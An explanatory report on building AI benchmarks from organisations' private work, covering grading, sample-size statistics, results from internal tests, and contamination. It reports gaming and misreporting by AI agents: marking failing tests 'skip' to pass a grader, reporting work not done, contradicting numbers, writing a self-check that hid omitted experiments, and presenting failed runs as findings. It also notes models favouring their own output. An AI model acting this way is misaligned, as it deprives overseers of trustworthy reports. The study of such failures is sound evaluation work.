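The person who writes the instruction usually knows the answer and can easily give it away. For example, a support worker's original message might be "Customer says the April invoice is £40 too high, can you look?" Rewriting it as "Fix the double charge on the day a customer changes plan" reveals that the error is a double charge and when it occurs.

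Jha and colleagues keep developers' requests word for word, partly because a rewritten request may no longer match what the developer wanted. Liu and colleagues rewrite theirs because the full requirements often emerged over a long conversation. In 32 of their 43 tasks, the final instruction includes clarifications that the user gave after the initial request. They also do not require the model to use names that appeared only in the AI-written solution.

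Stating more of the requirements in the instruction seems to raise scores a great deal. In PACE-Bench, eight models averaged 75.0 out of 100 on tasks where less than a quarter of the requirements were implicit, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. Scores were only weakly related to the length of the instruction and the size of the code change.

The builder must also fix the tools, the time and the number of attempts. For its own workplace tests, Epoch gave each model roughly the context a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a stricter setup for programming tasks, with three attempts, each in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. Its builders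 also switch off project settings that could override those of the test.

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p*, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. Rondon and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per bug and counted a bug as solved if any attempt passed. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt would be credited with solving it 88% of the time.

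An agent's tools also affect its results. Jha and colleagues found that files of notes on Meta's code raised a basic agent's success rate by 6.4 percentage points but did not help an agent with about three times as many tools.

The billing firm gives the model the frozen files and a working copy of the billing program, and turns off internet access. The model has four hours and one attempt.

### Three ways to score

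The firm should set its scoring rules before any model attempts the task, or it may adjust them to suit the answers. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, guards against this by recording a cryptographic hash of every task, answer and grading file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so it reveals later edits without revealing the contents.

The firm can use an automatic test that recalculates the customer's April invoice, a comparison with the fix it adopted, or a rubric (a list of criteria) that staff apply. These would treat four possible answers as follows:

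| Model's answer | Automatic test | Recorded answer | Staff rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same change as the engineer | Pass | Match | Full marks |
| Subtracts £40 from every invoice with a plan change | Pass | No match | Low marks, because it is wrong for customers on other plans |
| Finds the cause but charges the 16th at the old rate only | Fail | No match | Part marks |
| Corrects the invoices and the same mistake in credit notes | Pass | Partial match | Full marks, unless the rubric penalizes extra changes |

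**Automatic tests** are easy to run repeatedly, but they can pass bad work. In Google's study, an early agent produced a fix that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs. On manual inspection, only 43% of the bugs had a fix equivalent to the real one. Some of the other fixes may have been valid alternatives, so the gap may overstate how many bad fixes passed.

*BenchMeUp* (2026), a paper on automatically building software benchmarks, describes a cruder case. If a model marks a failing test as "skip", the check finds no failing tests and accepts the model's work. The grader should therefore confirm that the test ran.

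Good work can also fail a test. If the billing engineer's test calls a new function named `split_at_switch`, a model that fixes the bug but picks another name will fail. Rondon and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and dropped bugs whose tests depended on names or values that nobody could infer. The billing firm instead rewrites its test to check only the invoice total.

Infrastructure faults can also make a test unreliable. At Meta, such a fault could make a test fail on the unfixed code, and the test could then pass later whatever the model did. Jha and colleagues therefore ran each test three times on the unfixed code and counted only the third result, since the first two runs often failed while the system was starting up.

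**The recorded answer** suits questions with one correct result, such as which invoices were wrong. It works less well when several answers would be acceptable. *PROBE* is subtitled "Frontier Coding Agents Find Different Bugs Than Maintainers Fix", and a grader who checked only the maintainers' list could mark a real bug as a mistake. The record may also contain errors. Solutions that Alibaba had accepted averaged 98.35 out of 100 when Liu and colleagues scored them, and experts confirmed that the solutions lost points on things the requirements had explicitly asked for.

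**A rubric** can give credit for partial and alternative solutions. For PACE-Bench, one automated pass listed what was required without seeing the solution, and another listed what the solution changed without seeing the requirements. The researchers reconciled the two lists into 750 criteria, which experts from the business then reviewed. Each criterion has a weight *w* and a list of permitted alternatives. The score is 100 × Σ*wφ* / Σ*w*, where *φ* is 1 for a criterion the model met, 0.5 for one it partly met and 0 for one it missed. A solution counts as complete if it scores at least 95 and misses no criterion entirely.

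Liu and colleagues then tried to fool their own grader. Empty answers, unrelated changes and solutions to other tasks all scored zero. Code with the expected names but nothing inside scored 4.03.

The grader was a model, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with the staff consensus on 95.2% of the criteria. Agreement fell to 70.3% when it received only a brief description of each criterion without the detailed conditions, so precise wording is probably worth the experts' time. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested. It came fifth of the eight main models, which gives no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

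A rubric still omits whatever its writers did not think of, and it may give credit for following the organization's habits rather than for good work. A result can also be useless despite a high average score. Epoch judges answers by the standard it would apply to an employee's work, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an answer meeting 65% of the criteria still fails the task.

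Combining grading methods catches more faulty answers. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks* accepts an answer only if it passes every hidden test and a separate check of its engineering quality.

### When the model's answer is better

In April the billing firm corrected its invoices but missed the credit notes. A model that corrected both would have done better than the engineer, but it would lose points if graded by comparison with the recorded fix.

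The firm should measure the outcome where it can. For example, it can run both versions of the program on a year of old invoices and credit notes and count the errors. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, take this approach to research. They ask a model to invent a machine-learning technique, then report its improvement as a percentage of that of a human-designed technique the model had not seen. A score above 100% would mean that the model's technique was better.

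Other decisions leave no record of how the alternative would have turned out. If the firm refunded its customers and a model would have offered them credit, the record shows only how customers reacted to refunds. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) deals with a similar problem in deciding which proposed code changes to accept together. Past queues show only the results of the choices maintainers made, so the builders wrote 581 new changes and ran combinations of them to see which worked.

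For decisions that nobody can replay, the best option is probably a blind comparison, in which staff judge two answers without knowing which came from the model. If they prefer an answer that the rubric penalizes, the firm should correct the rubric and rescore every model.

### Checking that the task is solvable and unfamiliar

Running the adopted fix through the scoring system shows that a correct answer can pass. To check that someone could find that answer from the files supplied, the builder also needs a person who hasn't seen it to attempt the task with exactly what the model will get.

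In the billing example, a colleague from another team finds the double charge within an hour but can't tell whether the 16th should be charged at £40 or £55. The rule was in the contract that the lawyers removed. Without it, a model would have to guess, so the firm would be measuring luck. The lawyers agree to put back one sentence of the contract, without the customer's name.

Some checks take less work and look only at whether the evidence is there. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test set in a simulated company, had two reviewers judge whether its files contained enough evidence for 72 grading criteria. They agreed on 66, and the review found one real gap. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which uses the records of a fictional company, automates a similar check. A separate solver answers each question using only the records cited for it, without seeing the reference answer, and reports whether those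 records settle the question. A later stage checks the question against all the company's records, which can reveal a second valid answer that doesn't appear in the cited ones.

For the closed-book probe, the builder gives the model the instruction alone and asks for the answer several times. The builder should interpret a correct answer carefully, because the model may have guessed it. If the instruction describes a rental firm that overcharges customers who change plan mid-month, a good model may well guess that the program counts one day twice, which is a common programming mistake. A correct guess means the item is easier than it looked, but it isn't a sign of contamination. If the model names the firm's private function or mentions the credit notes, somebody has to find out where it got that information.

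To tell whether a model is guessing or recalling the firm's files, the firm can ask it about details that only the files contain, then ask the same questions about a made-up program that no model could have seen. Similar success on both suggests guessing. Failure on the questions about the real files is weaker evidence against memorization, because a model may recall a fix only once it sees the surrounding code. This check can also expose the test item to the model's developer, so the firm should run it last, when it is ready to use the item.

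### Which human to compare with

The engineer who fixed the bug is usually a poor comparison for the model, because they cannot attempt the task afresh and the ticket's opening and closing dates include time spent waiting for replies. Their answer may also be the work of several people. The Epoch employee who tested AI on his own job normally gets many comments on his drafts, for example, so he gave the model two rounds of feedback on its article. The engineer is more useful for explaining what happened and helping to write the rubric.

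A colleague who knows the firm's systems but not this bug is the better baseline for judging whether a model could do the firm's work. The colleague should have the same files and time limit as the model, and the graders should not know whose answer they are reading. The firm also has to make sure that the colleague has not already heard about the bug.

An outside expert starts with about as little knowledge of the firm as the model does, which makes the comparison of general skill fairer. But outside experts may spend most of their time learning how the billing program works, and a model that beats them may still be much worse than the staff. Outside experts also need permission to see confidential files.

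Epoch's tests use a quality standard instead of a timed contest. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met the standard in the November 2026 round.

### Staff time and small samples

The billing bug might take an engineer six hours to fix and the firm a week to turn into a test item. Automation can reduce the work. Jha and colleagues used a model to judge which requests tests could evaluate. It agreed with human judgment in 87 of 100 cases, about as often as the two human annotators had initially agreed with each other. Grading can be automated too. RAND, a research institute, found that in several cases a model with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. But institutional work often needs expert graders. Liu and colleagues still had business experts audit every criterion and three technical staff regrade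 one model's answers on all 750.

Only a small share of the original material ends up in the test. Meta began with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with 132 tasks. If a model solves about half the tasks, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points with 132 tasks and ±15 with 43. The three best models on Meta's test scored within about a point of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably.

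The items that remain after filtering may also differ from the organization's usual work. The median code change is 39 lines in Meta's test and 1,465 in Alibaba's, and Google's filters deliberately excluded large fixes. An organization may have to discard its messiest projects even if it wants to know how a model would handle them.

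## What have tests built from organizations' own work found?

The best models now fix most of the bugs in OpenAI's internal test. On broader jobs, such as designing a study or writing a research paper, they do much of the work but seldom meet the standard an organization sets for its staff. Published scores range from zero to 82%, but much of that variation comes from how strictly the testers grade. Most of the tests have too few items to distinguish between the leading models.

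### OpenAI's research bugs

The 41 bugs make up OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of models' ability to speed up research, because debugging often means searching through a lot of information and doesn't require new infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers eventually fixed every bug in the set. The test can therefore show how much of their past debugging a model could have done, but not whether it would find bugs they missed.

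The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks, in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI found in its own experiments, with no hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 out of 41 but no whole number out of 47, so the score probably does not count these six tasks on top of the 41. OpenAI calls the result a meaningful improvement over its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, one of the risk levels in its safety framework.

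A score from 41 items is imprecise. Suppose the bugs are a random sample of the hard bugs that come up at OpenAI, and the model can solve a fraction *p* of all such bugs. The 95% interval for *p* contains every value that satisfies

(32/41 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/41

which works out to about 63% to 88%. So the model very likely solves well over half of such bugs, but the test can't show whether it solves two-thirds or five-sixths of them. If OpenAI's threshold for High capability is below 88%, a model that truly meets it could have scored 78% through bad luck.

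Comparing two models on the same bugs is a little easier, because only the bugs that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the comparison. If the models are equally good, each of those bugs is like a coin toss. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs. A successor that solved the same 32 and five more would fall just short of the usual 5% standard of significance, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. With six more instead of five, it would meet the standard, with a score of 38 out of 41. A successor that solved all nine bugs that Astra missed but failed two that Astra had solved would also fall short, despite scoring 95%. Several attempts per bug would reduce the effect of chance on each bug's result, but the comparison would still depend on which 41 bugs OpenAI happened to have.

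Even a smaller test can detect a big difference. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges in which a model must break into software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. The software's maintainers knew about only one of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Even if Sol's one success was on a challenge that Astra failed, two equally capable models would produce a split at least this lopsided only about 1% of the time.

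KernelGen 1P, another test in the same system card, uses OpenAI's own hardware. A kernel is a small program that carries out a heavy calculation on a chip. The model receives a development environment, reference materials and tests, and must write a kernel that gives correct results and runs faster than a baseline. OpenAI also checks for shortcuts, such as doing the calculation on a different processor or manipulating the timer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's performance as strong, but how much this shows about the model's ability to replace its engineers depends on how good the baseline was.

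OpenAI has also had to retire internal tests. Models were nearing the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, so the test no longer distinguished between them well, and some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A proved unsolvable under test conditions. The current suite therefore consists of tasks that OpenAI chose partly because models could still improve on them.

### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI tests a wider range of work. For the October 2026 round of its Automation Reports, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. On average, each model's work met 65% of Epoch's criteria for an employee.

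The missing 35% may be the harder part. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. Models did better on coding and data analysis, although Mantell and Stewart note that open-weight models (those that anyone can download) struggled even with these tasks.

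Epoch removed one task because models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test that tracks what is left to automate, but the average score therefore understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. If Epoch keeps dropping solved tasks, the average could stay flat for years while models take over more of the work.

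In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about tests graded by a model.

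The gap between the two leaders is surprising because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap may be partly due to chance. With 11 tasks, as in October, an average lead of 17 points is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the lead across tasks is below about 25 points. It could easily be higher if a model does very well on some tasks and very badly on others.

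Some of the finished products may also have been public. Epoch routinely publishes work in four of the five areas: charts, short reports, interactive data tools and data-centre research. Research plans are less likely to appear online. Two of the three tasks in Epoch's earlier trial had published originals, but Hong and colleagues do not say in their summary which of the 11 did. Having seen an original would presumably raise a model's score, so exposure cannot explain why every model fell short, though it could help explain a gap between models. Epoch could check whether Fable 5.2's lead comes mainly from tasks with published originals by scoring those tasks separately from the rest.

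### Unpublished research directions

Models did worst when scientists had them pursue research that nobody had done yet. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 10 scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 proposed directions cover fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of them.

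Only the research direction was private. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to run the experiments and write a paper. It could search the web because there was no known answer to find. The scientists also set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. A Claude model turned these into draft task descriptions and grading criteria, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The agents saw all the conditions in advance, so hidden requirements cannot explain the failures.

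Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 submissions. To count as valid, a submission had to meet every criterion in three groups:

- **Integrity:** the claims match the code and the recorded results.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records are all there.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

No submission was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of those the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent reported work it had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. No other model passed it on any paper.

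Lee and colleagues then read the agents' work on 64 submissions. In 58 of them, an agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment in the incomplete schedule had run, so the program reported that nothing was missing. In 34 submissions, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it.

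Lack of time does not seem to be the explanation. The agents had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues relaunched them up to five times. DeepSeek's model ran for a median of 19.5 hours per paper and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9, yet Sol met far more of the criteria.

The score of zero results partly from the grading rule, which requires a paper to meet every criterion. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency. If a paper had 20 such criteria and the model met each independently at that rate, it would meet all 20 less than 3% of the time. The most common fault was a missing file or record, such as a dated plan or a training log, which affected 128 of the 135 submissions. The grader recorded 83 submissions as missing the scientific targets, so the other 52 failed for other reasons. No scientists attempted the same directions under the same rules, so it is hard to guess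 how many human papers would meet every criterion.

Fifteen directions are also too few to rule out occasional success. A model that produced a valid paper 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 15 tries.

GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times and also came first. Another OpenAI model was next best on integrity. Hong found that models prefer their own output, so the order at the top is less certain than the overall finding, because even with any favouritism the grader found no valid papers.

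Lee and colleagues have since released the tasks and the agents' work, so other researchers can now re-examine the submissions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) does so to study misattributed numbers in the papers. Later models may also train on the released directions and criteria. None of the 135 submissions is a valid paper that these models could copy, but they could learn a good deal from the recorded mistakes.

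### Company records and private code

Two tests of everyday company work come from businesses with a commercial interest in them. Turing's CompanyBench uses a financial-technology firm's records, including 148 million database rows and millions of Slack messages and Jira tickets. Ma and colleagues report that, over ten attempts at each of 64 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 passed every required check on 44.4% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 on 35.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18.3%.

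Running each of the 64 tasks ten times makes the test look bigger than it is. If all 640 attempts were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score would be about 4 points. If a model either always or never solved a given task, the margin would be about 12 points, the same as with one attempt per task. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so GPT-5.5's 8.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 may be due to chance.

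Turing describes four common mistakes:

- Models guessed which database tables to use without reading the firm's documentation.
- They searched at length for documents that did not exist, then gave up or guessed.
- They added plausible filters that nobody had requested, which dropped valid records.
- They got the right answer but did not post it to Slack or file the Jira ticket.

The last of these is a failure to finish the job, which can happen even when the analysis is sound, so a score that requires passing every check will understate how often the models analyzed the data correctly. Turing published results only for hard tasks, and it invites AI developers to request samples of its data. A test that leading models fail is good advertising for training data, although that doesn't make the results wrong.

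Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one, the model must fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some of the service's clients set their own tax rates, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax, and certain customers are exempt everywhere. Eight models each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%, behind the open-weight models GLM 5.3 (28.8%) and Kimi K3 (18.8%).

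With ten tasks, the margin of error on the top score is between 11 and 30 points, depending on how much a model's success varies between attempts at the same task. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four successful runs out of 80.

### Anthropic's internal tests

Less is public about Anthropic's tests on its own work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports the company's claim that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That would be a huge improvement if the set of tasks stayed the same. If the figure instead covers whatever staff asked Claude to do, part of the rise could reflect staff learning which tasks to give it and how to describe them. The success rate could also fall as the model improves, if staff give it harder work.

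Anthropic also measures how well models can substitute for its researchers. Its August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system named Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the substitution test, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5.

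On Anthropic's index of general capability, however, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to give it many general skills. That seems plausible, but a developer testing on material it also controls could produce the same pattern by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

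Such tests have become more important to Anthropic's safety case as its older tests have stopped being informative. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, explains that Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work by February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A survey can cover the whole job, including parts that no test covers, but it measures what colleagues believe about a model.

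### Where private and public rankings disagree

The headline percentages are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Test | Who ran it | Items | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | OpenAI | 41 bugs | Bugs solved | 78%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI | 11 tasks in October | Share of criteria met | 82%, Fable 5.2 in November |
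| Into the Unknown | University and laboratory researchers | 15 research directions | Papers that meet every criterion | 0%, all agents |
| CompanyBench | Turing, a data vendor | 64 hard tasks | Attempts that pass every check | 44%, GPT-5.5 |
| Real-SWE | Specific Labs, a vendor | 10 coding tasks | Attempts that solve the task | 39%, Fable 5.1 |
| Researcher-substitution test | Anthropic | Not public | Not public | 63%, Model 2 |

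GPT-6 Astra's research papers in *Into the Unknown* would have scored about 84% for completeness and sufficiency under Epoch's method, which gives credit for each criterion met, but they scored zero under the rule that Lee and colleagues used. Both scores are correct, but only the second comes close to measuring whether a scientist could use the papers as they stand.

Rankings are easier to compare than scores, and the rankings from these tests agree fairly well with those from public benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169. The same two models met the most criteria in *Into the Unknown*. Fable 5.1 was close behind on the index, with 166, and tied with GPT-6 Astra on the test built from Epoch's own work. OpenAI's results are also consistent, since GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol both on the internal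 bugs and on NanoGPT, which involves speeding up the training of a small language model.

Epoch's November round shows the clearest disagreement with the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in that month's *Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score but finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Real-SWE's results also differ from the index. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on the index, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra, but only 2.6 percentage points below it on Real-SWE's private code.

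Private tests can rank models differently from each other, as well as from public benchmarks. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol met more of the completeness and sufficiency criteria than Kimi K3, which met more than GLM 5.3. On Real-SWE, the order is reversed. Memorized answers could cause disagreements between public and private tests by inflating some models' public scores more than others', but they are an unlikely reason for this disagreement because neither test had published answers.

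Chance is the obvious alternative explanation, since one test had ten tasks and the other had 15. The software connecting the model to its tools also differed: GLM 5.3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code on Real-SWE and in a general-purpose agent kit on the research papers. The work was different too, and a model may be good at finding its way around a company's code but careless about whether a paper's claims match its records.

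The November gap may have similar explanations. An index of many benchmarks mostly measures performance on tasks with clear answers, while much of Epoch's work depends on judgment and presentation. People graded Epoch's tasks by hand, and they may prefer the charts and prose of one developer's models. Anthropic may also have put more effort into training its models for office work.

None of these tests has a matched public set like the one for SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks, so a low score on private work is not by itself evidence that public scores are inflated. Private material can also be easy for a strong model. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test built from 19 private programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts.

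## Does success on an unseen task show genuine skill?

Success on an unseen task does not by itself show genuine skill. A model can solve a task it has never seen because it has practised on hundreds like it, and it can fail one because it lacks a fact that every employee knows. A score on private work can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of skill, even if the organization has ruled out memorization.

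This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability the tester says it does. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Guarding against contamination is just one of the review's eight recommendations.

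### New items, familiar tasks

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked models to encode and decode newly written messages using the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4o got 82% of the English messages right with a shift of 3, 40% with a shift of 6 and 34% with a shift of 9. The method is the same for every shift, but a shift of 3 is much more common online. When the messages were random nonsense words, it got 16–20% right at each of these shifts.

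Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to contamination, but the messages were new, so it isn't contamination under the narrower definition given earlier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a task can be familiar to a model even when the item is new.

Institutional code has the same weakness. The billing firm's program is private, but it probably relies on public frameworks. A model that has trained on many public fixes for double-counted days may only need to recognize the bug to fix it.

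### Near-duplicates in training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that match a test item in substance but not in wording. They count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one benchmark problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did this with different names and a different method.

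Researchers searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the post-training sets for Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. Software picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site.

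Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduces a search tool that tolerates different wording and lists 36 further benchmark overlaps that only this kind of search flagged.

A private test can still overlap with a model's training data, since someone else may have had the same problem, and privacy makes the overlap harder to find. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes developers comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, near-duplicate search and a check of meaning, which they could do because they had the test items. With an institutional evaluation, the developer has the training data and the organization has the questions, so neither can make the comparison alone.

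To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The results varied a lot:

- **MuSR**, which tests reasoning about short stories: accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Rewritten duplicates helped as much as exact copies.
- **MBPP:** exact copies raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on the half they came from and to only 49% on the other half. Rewritten duplicates raised it to about 55% and 54%.
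- **ZebraLogic**, a set of logic puzzles: exact copies helped on both halves, but rewritten duplicates made little difference or lowered the score.

Fine-tuning on passages that were merely close in topic did not produce such gains, so the duplicates themselves seem to matter.

The researchers call the result "shallow generalization", meaning that the gains spread to other items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related tests. The evidence that they mostly don't spread to related tests is thin. Accuracy on the test paired with MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it when guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. On HumanEval, the programming test paired with MBPP, accuracy rose from 55% to 67% after training on rewritten duplicates.

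A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication, with four duplicates of each chosen test item per 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR whose items had not been duplicated than versions with clean training data. But the researchers estimated that rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. An organization's routine bugs may have as many near-duplicates as MBPP's exercises, but its more unusual problems may have none.

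### Training on the test task

A model can also get better at a type of test without training on anything equivalent to its items. In work first released in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding exercises and question-and-answer text to pre-training. They fitted the equation

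A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on each test.

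A second experiment suggests that the newer models had not memorized the answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned it. When the researchers instead listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The questions were the same, so the newer models were apparently just better at multiple choice.

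These models and benchmarks are old, but developers have since made this sort of preparation more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pre-training documents by their closeness to benchmark examples. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR (2026) points out in a note on its own measurements that any task that software can grade can become such a training exercise. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a test builder would more or less have to make tasks more realistic than the developers' own exercises.

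In many institutional evaluations, the model must fix a bug in a codebase, and hidden tests check the result. Models have presumably had a lot of practice at this and much less at planning a study, which may be one reason they do better on OpenAI's bugs than on unpublished research directions.

### When does practice count as skill?

Arguably, learning a type of task from many examples is what skill is. An engineer who has fixed a hundred date bugs isn't cheating when they fix another. On this view, only recall of the particular item should count as contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Spiesberger and colleagues also concede that developers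 may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training, in which case it might not matter much how well models handle unfamiliar ones.

This reply seems right for many purposes. The billing firm wants correct invoices and has little reason to care whether the model recognized the bug or found the cause by reasoning.

It has two weaknesses, though. The first is that recall of a particular item is not a clear-cut category. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a memory from several similar but not identical texts. A model that assembles a fix from twenty public fixes is doing something between recitation and skill.

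The bigger weakness is that a score earned through practice on similar problems predicts future performance only if the future work is as familiar as the test was. Suppose a model solves 80% of bugs that follow a familiar pattern and 30% of other bugs. If 70% of the bugs in the test follow familiar patterns, the model scores 65%. If the firm then uses it on a new product where only 20% of bugs are familiar, it will solve 40%.

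The answer depends partly on how the score will be used. Where the skill came from matters to someone judging whether models could do original research, but not to a firm that will give the model more of the same work. The answer also depends on a factual question, how far the gains from practice spread. If training on date bugs also made a model better at unfamiliar bugs, both sides would call the result skill. The HumanEval gain is some evidence that practice on one kind of task can help with others. To check, an organization could add a second set of tasks in the same field that follow less common patterns, making sure that the model scores well above chance on them.

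Unequal practice still makes models hard to compare. A remedy proposed in 2024 was to give every model the same practice before the test, which requires a large set of exercises. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs only one example plus practice on the test's own questions. Model rankings on two maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more consistent after this practice. The method changes the model's weights, so an organization could use it on downloadable models but generally not on commercial models accessed through a developer's servers.

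### What staff know and a model does not

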